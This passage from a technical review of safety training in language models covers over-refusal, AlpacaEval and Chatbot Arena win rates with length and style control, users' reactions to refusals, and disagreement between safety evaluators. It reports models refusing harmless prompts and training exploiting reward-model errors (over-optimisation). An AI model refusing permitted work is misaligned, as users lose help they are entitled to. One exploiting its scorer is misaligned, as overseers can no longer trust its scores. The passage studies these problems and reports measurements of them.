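| Alpaca-7B | Dataset's own | 66.3 | 86.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | NEST | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset's own | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | NEST | 3.5 | 45.8 |

Every model lost much of its safety. The NEST models ended slightly safer in all three cases, but this is weak evidence that they retained safety better. For Alpaca and Vicuna, the NEST models ended safer only because they started with a lower rate of harmful answers, and that rate then rose more than it did in the models trained on ordinary pairs.

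The evidence on retention is stronger for supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one on fixed refusals and one on natural explanations of why a request is harmful, and then trained both on school mathematics. The first version's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent, and the second's fell from 67.7 to 34.2 per cent.

Natural answers did not reduce over-refusal on XSTest, which Zhang and colleagues ran only on the fine-tuned Llama models. The version trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2 per cent of the safe prompts and the NEST version refused 9.6 per cent, a difference of one prompt. They refused 76.0 and 75.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts, respectively. The lack of improvement is somewhat surprising because *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings make models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when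 the openings contain no refusal. NEST may have changed how the model declines without changing which prompts it learned to decline.

The longer answers may be less safe. GPT-4o rated how much usable harmful detail the models' AdvBench answers contained. At a moderate threshold, the NEST version did better than the fixed-refusal version, with 20.8 per cent of answers exceeding the threshold against 23.5 per cent. At a stricter threshold it did worse, with 5.2 per cent against 4.0 per cent, a difference of only six answers.

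A developer can adopt part of this approach cheaply by having the model write its own refusals. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones the model produced under a special instruction, and chose the model's own as the preferred responses for DPO.

### Pairs that penalise needless refusals

The more direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer as the winner and a refusal as the loser. Developers also use such pairs outside safety training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that call software tools, treats a refusal as a losing answer when the model has the tool it needs.

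In their Arabic DPO runs, Zbib and colleagues included pairs that penalise needless refusals of harmless prompts. Three of the models then refused fewer harmless prompts but also fewer harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused more of both, so penalising needless refusals on some harmless prompts evidently does not guarantee fewer refusals on others.

The developer's choice of harmless prompts may matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues turned their cleaned prompts into 248 training examples with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. They combined each set with the same harmful prompts and refusals for supervised fine-tuning. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones, with refusals detected by keywords.

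| Model | Harmless training examples | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No safety training | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3 | About 22,000 general | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 248 matched | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | No safety training | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | About 22,000 general | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 248 matched | 28.5 | 3.2 |

With the matched examples, both models refused far fewer harmless prompts, but safety fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The toy model predicts the drop in refusals, since only the matched prompts contain the misleading cues. The size of the gain is less certain, because the Llama model trained with general examples refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems, which suggests that this baseline's training had gone badly wrong. Zbib and colleagues, by contrast, brought refusals of harmless prompts below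 20 per cent on one model by mixing in general helpful answers. Xue and colleagues' own figures show refusals rising from 6.5 to 28.5 per cent on Llama 3 and from 3.9 to 28.5 per cent on Qwen2.5, although they write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training. Both models still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

Chen and colleagues keep the look-alikes but change how the model learns from them. Their method, GOAL, finds the few directions that dominate the gradients from harmful prompts and removes those directions from the updates on harmless look-alikes. A second loss term separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. They decided against weakening the harmful prompts' gradients because the model needs them to learn to refuse. GOAL's relative improvement over the next-best method was up to 14 per cent on over-refusal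 scores and up to 1.2 per cent on safety. These figures come from supervised fine-tuning and may not hold for DPO, where updates on harmful prompts also lower the probability of complying.

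## Measuring helpfulness with win rates and length control

Refusal rates measure how often a model declines harmless requests, but not how good its other answers are. To measure that, studies of the trade-off often report a win rate, which depends on the prompts, the comparison model, the judge and the length of the answers. Length needs particular care after safety training, because refusals are usually short.

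### From prompts to a percentage

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind BFPO's helpfulness scores, has 805 fixed instructions chosen to represent what users typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, in which the tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70.

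Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a model whose answer always comes first will get a 60 per cent win rate against an equally good model. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which cancels this bias on average. Judging each pair in both orders cancels it more exactly but doubles the number of judgements.

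Evaluators also need a rule for ties. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40 per cent when ties count as losses, 55 per cent when each tie counts as half a win, and 57 per cent when ties are excluded. AlpacaEval doesn't need such a rule because its judge can give a probability of 0.5 that the model's response is better.

The case for using a language model as the judge rests on its agreement with people. For example, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. LMSYS is the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, a website where users question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

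If the remaining disagreements were random errors, they would only pull win rates towards 50 per cent. If one verdict in five were reversed at random, a true win rate of 70 per cent would appear as 62 per cent. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more serious, because they can change which model comes out ahead.

### Why scores from different set-ups do not compare

The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, as AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* from that period shows. In Bradley–Terry terms, a model whose reward is 2 higher than Davinci003's and 2 lower than GPT-4 Turbo's would win 88 per cent of comparisons with Davinci003 and 12 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo.

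The same problem arises with the studies in the earlier sections. Wachi and colleagues' helpfulness-only model won 79.2 per cent of its comparisons and BFPO won 13.33 per cent, but we can't tell from these two figures which trained model is more helpful. Wachi and colleagues compared their model with Alpaca-7B, which wins only 2.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

Changing the judge has a smaller but still substantial effect. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same set of competitors against GPT-4 Turbo. The scores include the length correction explained below.

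| Judge | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Mistral Large (%) | GPT-4, June 2023 (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but comparing scores from different judges can reverse it. Mistral Large gets 45.5 per cent when it judges itself, and Claude 3 Opus gets 40.4 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, although every judge rates Opus higher than Mistral Large. Mistral Large is particularly generous to itself, but it also gives every other competitor a higher score than the other two judges do.

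Some studies have the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing two answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa, for example, use the prompts from AlpacaEval and ArenaHard but score answers from 1 to 5, so their results cannot be compared with published win rates on the same prompts. Scoring answers separately requires no comparison model, and LMSYS found that GPT-4's scores for single answers also matched human preferences well, but the results still depend on the judge.

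### How much a few hundred prompts can show

If a model's true win rate is p and the evaluator uses n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured win rate is √( p(1 − p)/n ). It is somewhat smaller when the judge gives probabilities instead of a win or loss. The table shows the standard error in percentage points.

| Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin at 50% | Standard error at 13% |
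|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 2.9 | ±5.7 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 1.5 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 1.2 |

The uncertainty is larger for a difference between two models. With 300 prompts and win rates near 50 per cent, two models must differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The required difference is smaller if both models tend to win on the same prompts. In the main BFPO experiment, BFPO and IPO differ by a fraction of a point on AlpacaEval, which is well within the error. These figures exclude variation between training runs, which more prompts cannot reduce.

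### Longer answers win more often

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra length comes only from a change in the prompt. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 per cent. The win rate was 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible. Changing the prompt can affect the win rate more than changing the model. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were almost level under standard prompting, at 15.7 and 15.8 per cent, but asking for detail raised Claude's win rate to 24.4 per cent.

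People also prefer longer responses to some extent. AlpacaEval originally did not control for length because human annotators showed similar biases in the data its designers analysed. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models wordier, and the judge rewarded this in ways people probably would not.

DPO can also unintentionally make a model's answers longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that models trained with DPO exploited length significantly. They link this to the models' behaviour on answers unlike those in their training data. Adding a regularisation term against length improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20 per cent, even though the GPT-4 judge favoured long answers.

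The DPO loss may also make answers longer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising each token's by 0.1 nats widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers by 10 nats if the preferred answer has 100 tokens, and by 30 if it has 300. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. It also introduces a variant of the loss that separates the preference for verbosity from the rest of the likelihood. Models trained with this variant performed better than those trained with DPO, and their answers were 10 to 40 per cent shorter.

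One can also put a price on length before deriving the loss. If the objective subtracts α for every token, the same steps that lead to DPO give

loss = −log σ( βg + α × (length of winner − length of loser) ).

With α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. The length difference works as a margin, like the safety score in MODPO.

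Safety pairs may instead favour shorter answers, since the winner can be a brief refusal and the loser a full set of instructions. DPO could therefore make a model's answers longer or shorter depending on the mix of helpfulness and safety pairs, and a raw win rate would partly reflect that mix.

### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the comparison model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

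P(tested model wins on prompt x) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(D/s) + ψ × γ_x ).

The model term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the comparison model in log-odds.

In the length term, D is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the comparison model's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model vary with length.

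In the last term, γ_x describes how difficult prompt x is for the comparison model, and ψ sets how much that matters for the model being tested. A comparison model might, for instance, be much better at programming than at other tasks. Including each prompt's difficulty makes the estimates of the other terms more precise.

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues set D to zero and leave everything else as it is:

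length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over prompts of σ( θ + ψ γ_x ).

As an invented example, suppose θ = −0.5, φ = 1 and ψ = 1, with γ = 0.5 for an easy prompt and γ = −0.5 for a hard one. The length term is 0.6 for a verbose version of the model, whose answers are 0.69 standard deviations longer than the comparison model's, and −0.6 for a concise version, whose answers are shorter by the same amount.

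| Invented model | Easy prompt (%) | Hard prompt (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose version | 65 | 40 | 52 | 38 |
| Concise version | 35 | 17 | 26 | 38 |

The verbose version appears to beat the comparison model and the concise one to lose badly. With the length term set to zero, both versions win 50 per cent of the time on the easy prompt and 27 per cent on the hard one, averaging 38 per cent.

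The regression keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself still scores 50 per cent, and the scores for the two sides of a comparison still add up to 100 per cent. Dividing a win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

Dubois and colleagues first use data from more than 120 models together to estimate the difficulty of all 805 prompts, with ψ fixed at 1. They then hold those difficulties constant and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the old scores unchanged. The separate fitting also means that φ comes only from the answers of the model being tested, which matters when some of those answers are refusals.

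### How well the correction works

The correction removes much of the effect of asking for shorter or longer answers:

| Model | Raw: verbose (%) | Raw: standard (%) | Raw: concise (%) | Controlled: verbose (%) | Controlled: standard (%) | Controlled: concise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
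| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

Across the models tested, the standard deviation over the three instructions fell from 25 to 10 per cent of the score. Mixtral's length-controlled score hardly changes, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scores 12 points higher with the verbose instruction than with the concise one. Some of that difference may be remaining bias, but a model that tries to be as brief as possible may also leave out things a reader would want.

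Controlling for length raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28 per cent longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent and lost 8 places. Proprietary models generally gained, and the largest losses were among open models trained on preferences.

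Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from human votes in Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the length correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data to see how easily such a difference could arise, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The higher correlation suggests that the raw score depended on length more than human votes do. It cannot show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena's voters also favour long answers.

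Two simpler corrections worked less well. One averages the win rate for answers longer than the comparison model's with the win rate for shorter ones, and the other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. They raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.95 and 0.96, and both left a relative spread of 15 per cent across the three instructions.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

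LMSYS later made a similar correction to human votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one strength for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style differences to that regression: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers, (A − B)/(A + B), and then standardises the result. Before standardisation, a difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

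Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Style control moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. If users prefer longer answers because they contain better reasoning, the regression attributes the effect of that reasoning to length and lowers the model's score.

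Unlike Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, Arena-Hard, the source of the ArenaHard prompts in the comparison with Suan, uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts. Arena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, stressed this difference in a reply to critics who had reported a 112 per cent gain from training on Chatbot Arena data. It said that the critics had measured the gain on Arena-Hard and so had not shown that the same training would improve a model's standing with human voters.

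More recent work questions whether a single length term is enough. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability (qualities such as correctness and lack of toxicity) and information mass (the amount of information in the answer). Length affects the verdict through information mass. The paper proposes AdapAlpaca, which adjusts the win rate by comparing answers of similar length instead of fitting a regression across all lengths.

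Trained reward models, which some safety studies use to score helpfulness, are also biased towards longer answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates this bias as the average reward of answers with similar lengths and subtracts it from each score. The correction improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of whether such models pick the better of two answers.

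### When the short answer is a refusal

All these corrections treat length as separate from quality. But a very short answer from a safety-trained model may be a refusal, and refusing a harmless request is unhelpful. If the regression attributes that loss of helpfulness to length, setting the length term to zero removes the loss from the score.

In a second invented example, a model matches the comparison model in quality and length on 80 per cent of the prompts, so it wins half of those comparisons. It refuses the other 20 per cent in one line and wins only 2 per cent of those. Its raw win rate is 40.4 per cent.

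The length term is zero for every real answer, and tanh(D/s) is about −0.99 for every refusal. If we fit the regression without any restraint on φ, and prompt difficulty is unrelated to the refusals, the best fit has θ = 0 and φ = 3.9, which reproduces both win rates exactly. Setting the length term to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate of 50 per cent. The correction has removed the effect of the refusals, so this model scores the same as one that answers everything.

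Real data are less extreme than this example. Ordinary answers also vary in length, and if their length has only a modest effect on the verdicts, they keep φ lower. A model that explains its refusals at length would also get less credit for brevity. The example shows a weakness in the method, but how much it affects actual safety-trained models is an open question.

Dubois and colleagues designed the closest published test to catch cheating. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the comparison model's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent but a length-controlled rate of 25.9 per cent. In the final version of the method, they discourage large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model before it attributes any to length. This reduced the length-controlled rate to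 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate.

The regression treats truncated answers and refusals similarly because both are very short and nearly always lose. The safeguard removed about 60 per cent of the undeserved gain in that test. A model that refuses a few per cent of prompts would gain far less even without the safeguard, so these figures do not apply directly to such a model.

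Chatbot Arena's version of the correction looks safer in this respect because all models share one length coefficient, which refusals by a single model can hardly change. Suppose each refusal by the same invented model is three standard deviations shorter than the competing response. With LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249, removing the effect of length would raise a refusal's chance of winning from 2 to only about 4 per cent, and the model's overall win rate by less than half a point.

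An evaluator could protect AlpacaEval in a similar way by adding a refusal term to the regression and keeping it when setting the length term to zero. The regression would then attribute most of the loss to the refusal term. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible style feature, but removing its effect along with the others would have the opposite result, because the score would then estimate how good a model would be if it never refused.

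The correction in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* could have the same problem. If most of the very short answers in a dataset are refusals, their average reward is low, and subtracting it would make a typical refusal score like an average answer.

### Do people dislike refusals for being short?

Evidence from users suggests that they dislike refusals mostly for the refusal itself rather than for being short, which weakens the case for correcting for length. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and used it to find refusals in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time, presumably less than half because many votes were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent of the time, and 4 per cent when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

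Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, did better, winning 13 per cent of the time against ordinary answers. Neither kind of refusal gives users what they asked for, so the difference suggests that users also react to the reason a model gives. Pasch also found that users judged ethical refusals less harshly when the refusal was detailed and fitted the prompt, or when the request was highly sensitive. Detailed refusals tend to be longer, so part of their advantage may come from length rather than the explanation.

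*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that sometimes decline to answer. Adding explanations made the refusals longer and more informative, and raised users' average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Most of the dissatisfaction remained, however, and refusals still ranked below every other kind of answer, including answers the model had made up. Satisfaction can therefore be a misleading measure of helpfulness, since users rated confident false answers above honest refusals.

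When a model declines a request, what it offers instead may matter more than the length of its answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. Partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive had almost no effect on the ratings.

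*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in logs of real conversations with 15 models. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

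This method holds the request nearly constant, which a comparison between two different models cannot do. It covers only requests that a moderation tool marked as at least slightly risky, and it measures whether the conversation continued, not whether the user got anything useful. A user may even stay to retry the refused request. Kireyev also treats all refusals alike regardless of length, so the estimates combine the effects of refusing and of being brief.

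*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models used as judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than human users do. A win rate from such a judge could therefore understate how much helpfulness users lose when a model refuses too often, even before any correction for length.

### Harmless prompts, harmful prompts

AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly ordinary requests, so a high win rate shows that a model is useful but not that it is safe. In the main BFPO experiment, the model trained with DPO on a naive data mix had a higher AlpacaEval score than the one trained with BFPO, but fewer than half of its answers to harmful prompts were harmless.

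AlpacaEval is also a weak test of over-refusal. Few of its prompts resemble harmful ones, so a model could refuse many of XSTest's questions and hardly any of AlpacaEval's. Even refusals of ordinary prompts may not be noticeable when the comparison model is strong. If a model with a win rate of 13 per cent starts to refuse a random 5 per cent of the prompts and loses those comparisons, its win rate falls to about 12.4 per cent, a change of half a standard error. A model that started at 50 per cent would lose 2.5 points. Refusals are therefore easier to detect when a safety-trained model is compared with its own starting model, as Wachi and colleagues did, than when it is compared with GPT-4 Turbo.

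On harmful prompts, a win rate for helpfulness can reward the wrong behaviour. A judge that considers only how well an answer follows the request will prefer clear instructions for a crime to a refusal, as the annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF could. A falling win rate on such prompts might mean that safety training worked. Wachi and colleagues avoided this problem by judging helpfulness only on harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues also measured it on the risky questions of Do-Not-Answer, where the meaning of a higher score depends on how the judge treats harmful help.

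### Reading AlpacaEval scores after safety training

A published AlpacaEval score can be either a raw or a length-controlled win rate. Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that their BFPO scores are length-controlled. Their results tables list one AlpacaEval score for each model, without the raw win rate or the average answer length.

The missing figures matter most for the model trained with DPO on safety data alone, which scored 4.34 per cent, compared with 10.99 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness data. If refusals were the only cause of this gap, the safety-trained model would have to refuse about 60 per cent of ordinary instructions. An example from Zhang and colleagues suggests another cause. Asked for a code snippet showing a Python loop, the safety-trained model replied with one sentence about what loops can do and no code.

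That reply is short and unhelpful, so the length correction could treat it much like a refusal, even though it isn't one. If the published scores are length-controlled, the correction may have attributed some of the lost usefulness to brevity, and the true loss would be larger than the scores suggest. If the scores are raw, part of the gap may come from the judge's preference for longer answers, which DPO on helpfulness data tends to produce.

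The three identical AlpacaEval scores in the paper's second experiment were probably a copying error. The full results table instead lists 13.07 for DPO, 13.74 for IPO and 12.56 for reinforcement learning. BFPO still scores highest, but its lead over IPO is only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of either score.

A study would need to report the raw and length-controlled win rates, the average answer length and the refusal rate on the same prompts to separate the possible causes of a low score. If the two win rates differed widely and the model rarely refused, short answers would probably explain the low score. If the model often refused, the raw win rate would better reflect how much help users had lost.

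## Measuring harmlessness, and where evaluators disagree

Safety scores, like win rates, depend on the evaluator. Studies of the trade-off use cost models, safety classifiers, general-purpose language models given a scoring guide, and human raters. Their judgements differ somewhat on which answers are safe and much more on which are helpful.

### What each evaluator counts as safe

A cost model counts an answer as safe if its cost is zero or less, so the harmless ratio treats a cost of 0.1 the same as a cost of 20. Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. both use the "unified" Beaver cost model from the Peking University group behind PKU-SafeRLHF.

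Safety classifiers usually work from a list of harms. Alami and colleagues count an answer as safe if Meta's Llama Guard 3 places it in none of six categories, such as criminal planning, hate speech and illegal weapons. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, instead checks whether the answer carries out the specific harmful behaviour the prompt asks for.

A general language model can judge safety if given written instructions. Kim and colleagues give GPT-4 a guide that lists 14 kinds of harm and ask it for a score from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 is safe. Nguyen and colleagues ask DeepSeek-V4 for "safe" or "unsafe", using a list of 13 kinds of harm that leaves out controversial politics. Kim and colleagues also tell GPT-4 that an answer with no safety problems should try to offer more helpful information, so their average harmlessness score partly measures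 helpfulness.

An empty answer contains no hate speech, weapons advice or help with a crime, so it passes any test that defines safety as the absence of harm. An irrelevant answer passes for the same reason, as does garbled output from a model damaged by training. A trained scorer might still give an empty text an unexpected score, but nothing in its labels implies that such a text is harmful.

Tests for refusals can treat the same answer differently. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, counts a blank response as a refusal. A model that never wrote anything could therefore have both a harmless ratio and an over-refusal rate of 100 per cent.

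### Over-optimisation against the evaluator

Kim and colleagues scored their 7-billion-parameter models with an older pair of Beaver reward and cost models (version 1.0), the unified pair, and GPT-4, each on a different helpfulness scale. With the older pair, the least helpful of the six models gets 0 and the most helpful gets 10. Scores from the unified pair use the earlier scale, on which the fine-tuned starting model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

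| Training | Harmless, older (%) | Harmless, unified (%) | Harmless, GPT-4 (%) | Helpful, older | Helpful, unified | Helpful, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45.3 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.25 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 4.32 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | 48.9 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 5.43 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 73.0 | 75.7 | 83.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.69 |
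| Safe RLHF | 91.3 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 7.68 |
| SafeDPO | 96.0 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 8.14 |

All three sets of evaluators rank the models in the same order by harmless ratio, but each ranks a different model first for helpfulness. The older reward model gives Safe RLHF a helpfulness score of 10 and SafeDPO 1.3, while the other two sets of evaluators rate SafeDPO slightly above Safe RLHF.

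Kim and colleagues attribute Safe RLHF's high score to over-optimisation, in which training exploits a scorer's errors as well as its accurate scores. The older reward model has almost the same architecture, training data and settings as the one used in Safe RLHF's training, so it probably shares many of its errors.

Suppose a scorer's output is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers that score 3 above average have, on average, a true quality 1.5 above average and an error of 1.5. A second scorer with unrelated errors would give these answers about 1.5, while a scorer with nearly the same errors would give them nearly 3. Reinforcement learning can make this overestimate worse, because it keeps moving the model towards the highest-scoring answers, including those unlike any in the scorer's training data.

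The results fit over-optimisation much better than a general difference in how the two reward models score helpfulness. Safe RLHF scores twice as high as DPO on helpfulness labels with the older reward model, but less than half as high with the unified one. The two reward models rank the other five models almost identically, and none of those five learned from a reward model.

The older cost model shows a similar effect only in the average harmlessness score, which is 11.8 for Safe RLHF and 7.7 for SafeDPO, although Safe RLHF has the lower harmless ratio. Safe RLHF trains against average cost, so it can improve its score by making safe answers look even safer. Kim and colleagues' statement that Safe RLHF appears to beat every other method on harmlessness with these scorers is true only of the average.

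The unified scorers are not fully independent either, since the same group published both pairs. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The unified reward model gave SafeDPO a mean helpfulness of 4.4 and Safe RLHF 3.2, a gap of about twice its standard error. With only three runs each, this is weak evidence that SafeDPO is more helpful. The difference in average cost was over five times its standard error, which is much stronger evidence that SafeDPO is safer by this measure.

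Over-optimisation can also affect DPO when a scorer labels the preference pairs, as in Constrained DPO and MoCAN. A milder form arises when developers use the evaluator to choose settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiment with the best-scoring values from their sweeps of C and λ. They then used the same unified scorers to compare BSO with competing methods. Unless they chose the settings on separate prompts, some of BSO's lead may come from settings that scored well by chance.

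### Human raters and GPT-4 disagree on helpfulness

Kim and colleagues also ran a human study on the last 100 prompts of the test set. Three models each wrote two answers to every prompt, and five raters who had passed a screening test marked each answer as safe or unsafe and as helpful or unhelpful.

| Model | Safe, human raters (%) | Helpful, human raters (%) | Helpfulness, GPT-4 (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
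| Fine-tuning only | 43.0 | 86.8 | 4.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2 | 49.7 | 7.68 |
| SafeDPO | 94.3 | 49.9 | 8.14 |

With 200 answers per model, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF differ by about two answers on safety and less than one on helpfulness, so the human study cannot show which method is better. Human evaluators clearly rated the fine-tuned model the most helpful of the three, whereas GPT-4 rated it the least helpful.

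The raters' instructions explain most of this reversal. Under them, helpfulness "does not consider aspects of safety, such as morality and personal safety". In one example, a frustrated pet owner asks how to abuse the animal without anyone noticing. Kim and colleagues told raters to mark an answer with practical tactics as helpful but harmful, and one that suggested ways to calm down as harmless but unhelpful.

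GPT-4's guide for scoring helpfulness lists nine qualities of a helpful answer, including accuracy, completeness and politeness, but contains no instruction to ignore safety. When a user wanted to hurt people of another race, GPT-4 scored a detailed answer 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. It scored SafeDPO's answer, which rejected racism and suggested ways to overcome prejudice, 8 out of 10.

Either definition could suit some purpose, but the choice largely decides the result here because most test prompts ask for something harmful. A model that properly declines these requests has to lose helpfulness under the raters' instructions, but it gains both helpfulness and safety under GPT-4's guide. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF fall between the two. According to Kim and colleagues, annotators often marked answers like the calming advice as both safe and helpful, as they did with the warning against bribery.

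Across all eight models that Kim and colleagues scored with GPT-4, including SACPO and P-SACPO, the correlation between helpfulness and the harmless ratio is 0.99. With the unified scorers it is −0.39. GPT-4's helpfulness score therefore adds little information to its harmless ratio on these prompts, and a researcher who uses both to claim that a method improves helpfulness and harmlessness may be counting one improvement twice.

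The same concern applies to Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation with DeepSeek-V4, in which BSO came first on both goals, because their helpfulness guide is nearly identical to Kim and colleagues'. BSO's lead on the unified reward model is better evidence, because that model does not reward safety so directly.

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the effect of safety by comparing only pairs in which both answers were safe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO's win rate for helpfulness fell from 84.5 to 62.1 per cent against DPO trained on helpfulness labels, and from 65.9 to 59.7 per cent against Safe RLHF. They conclude that SafeDPO is more helpful even when safety is set aside. They may be right, but two safe answers to a harmful prompt are often both refusals, and a judge may prefer the more careful one. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well SafeDPO handles ordinary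 requests.

### How far safety judges agree

Whether an answer is a refusal is much easier to judge than whether it is harmful. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three language models judge translations and summaries. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.98. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

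κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

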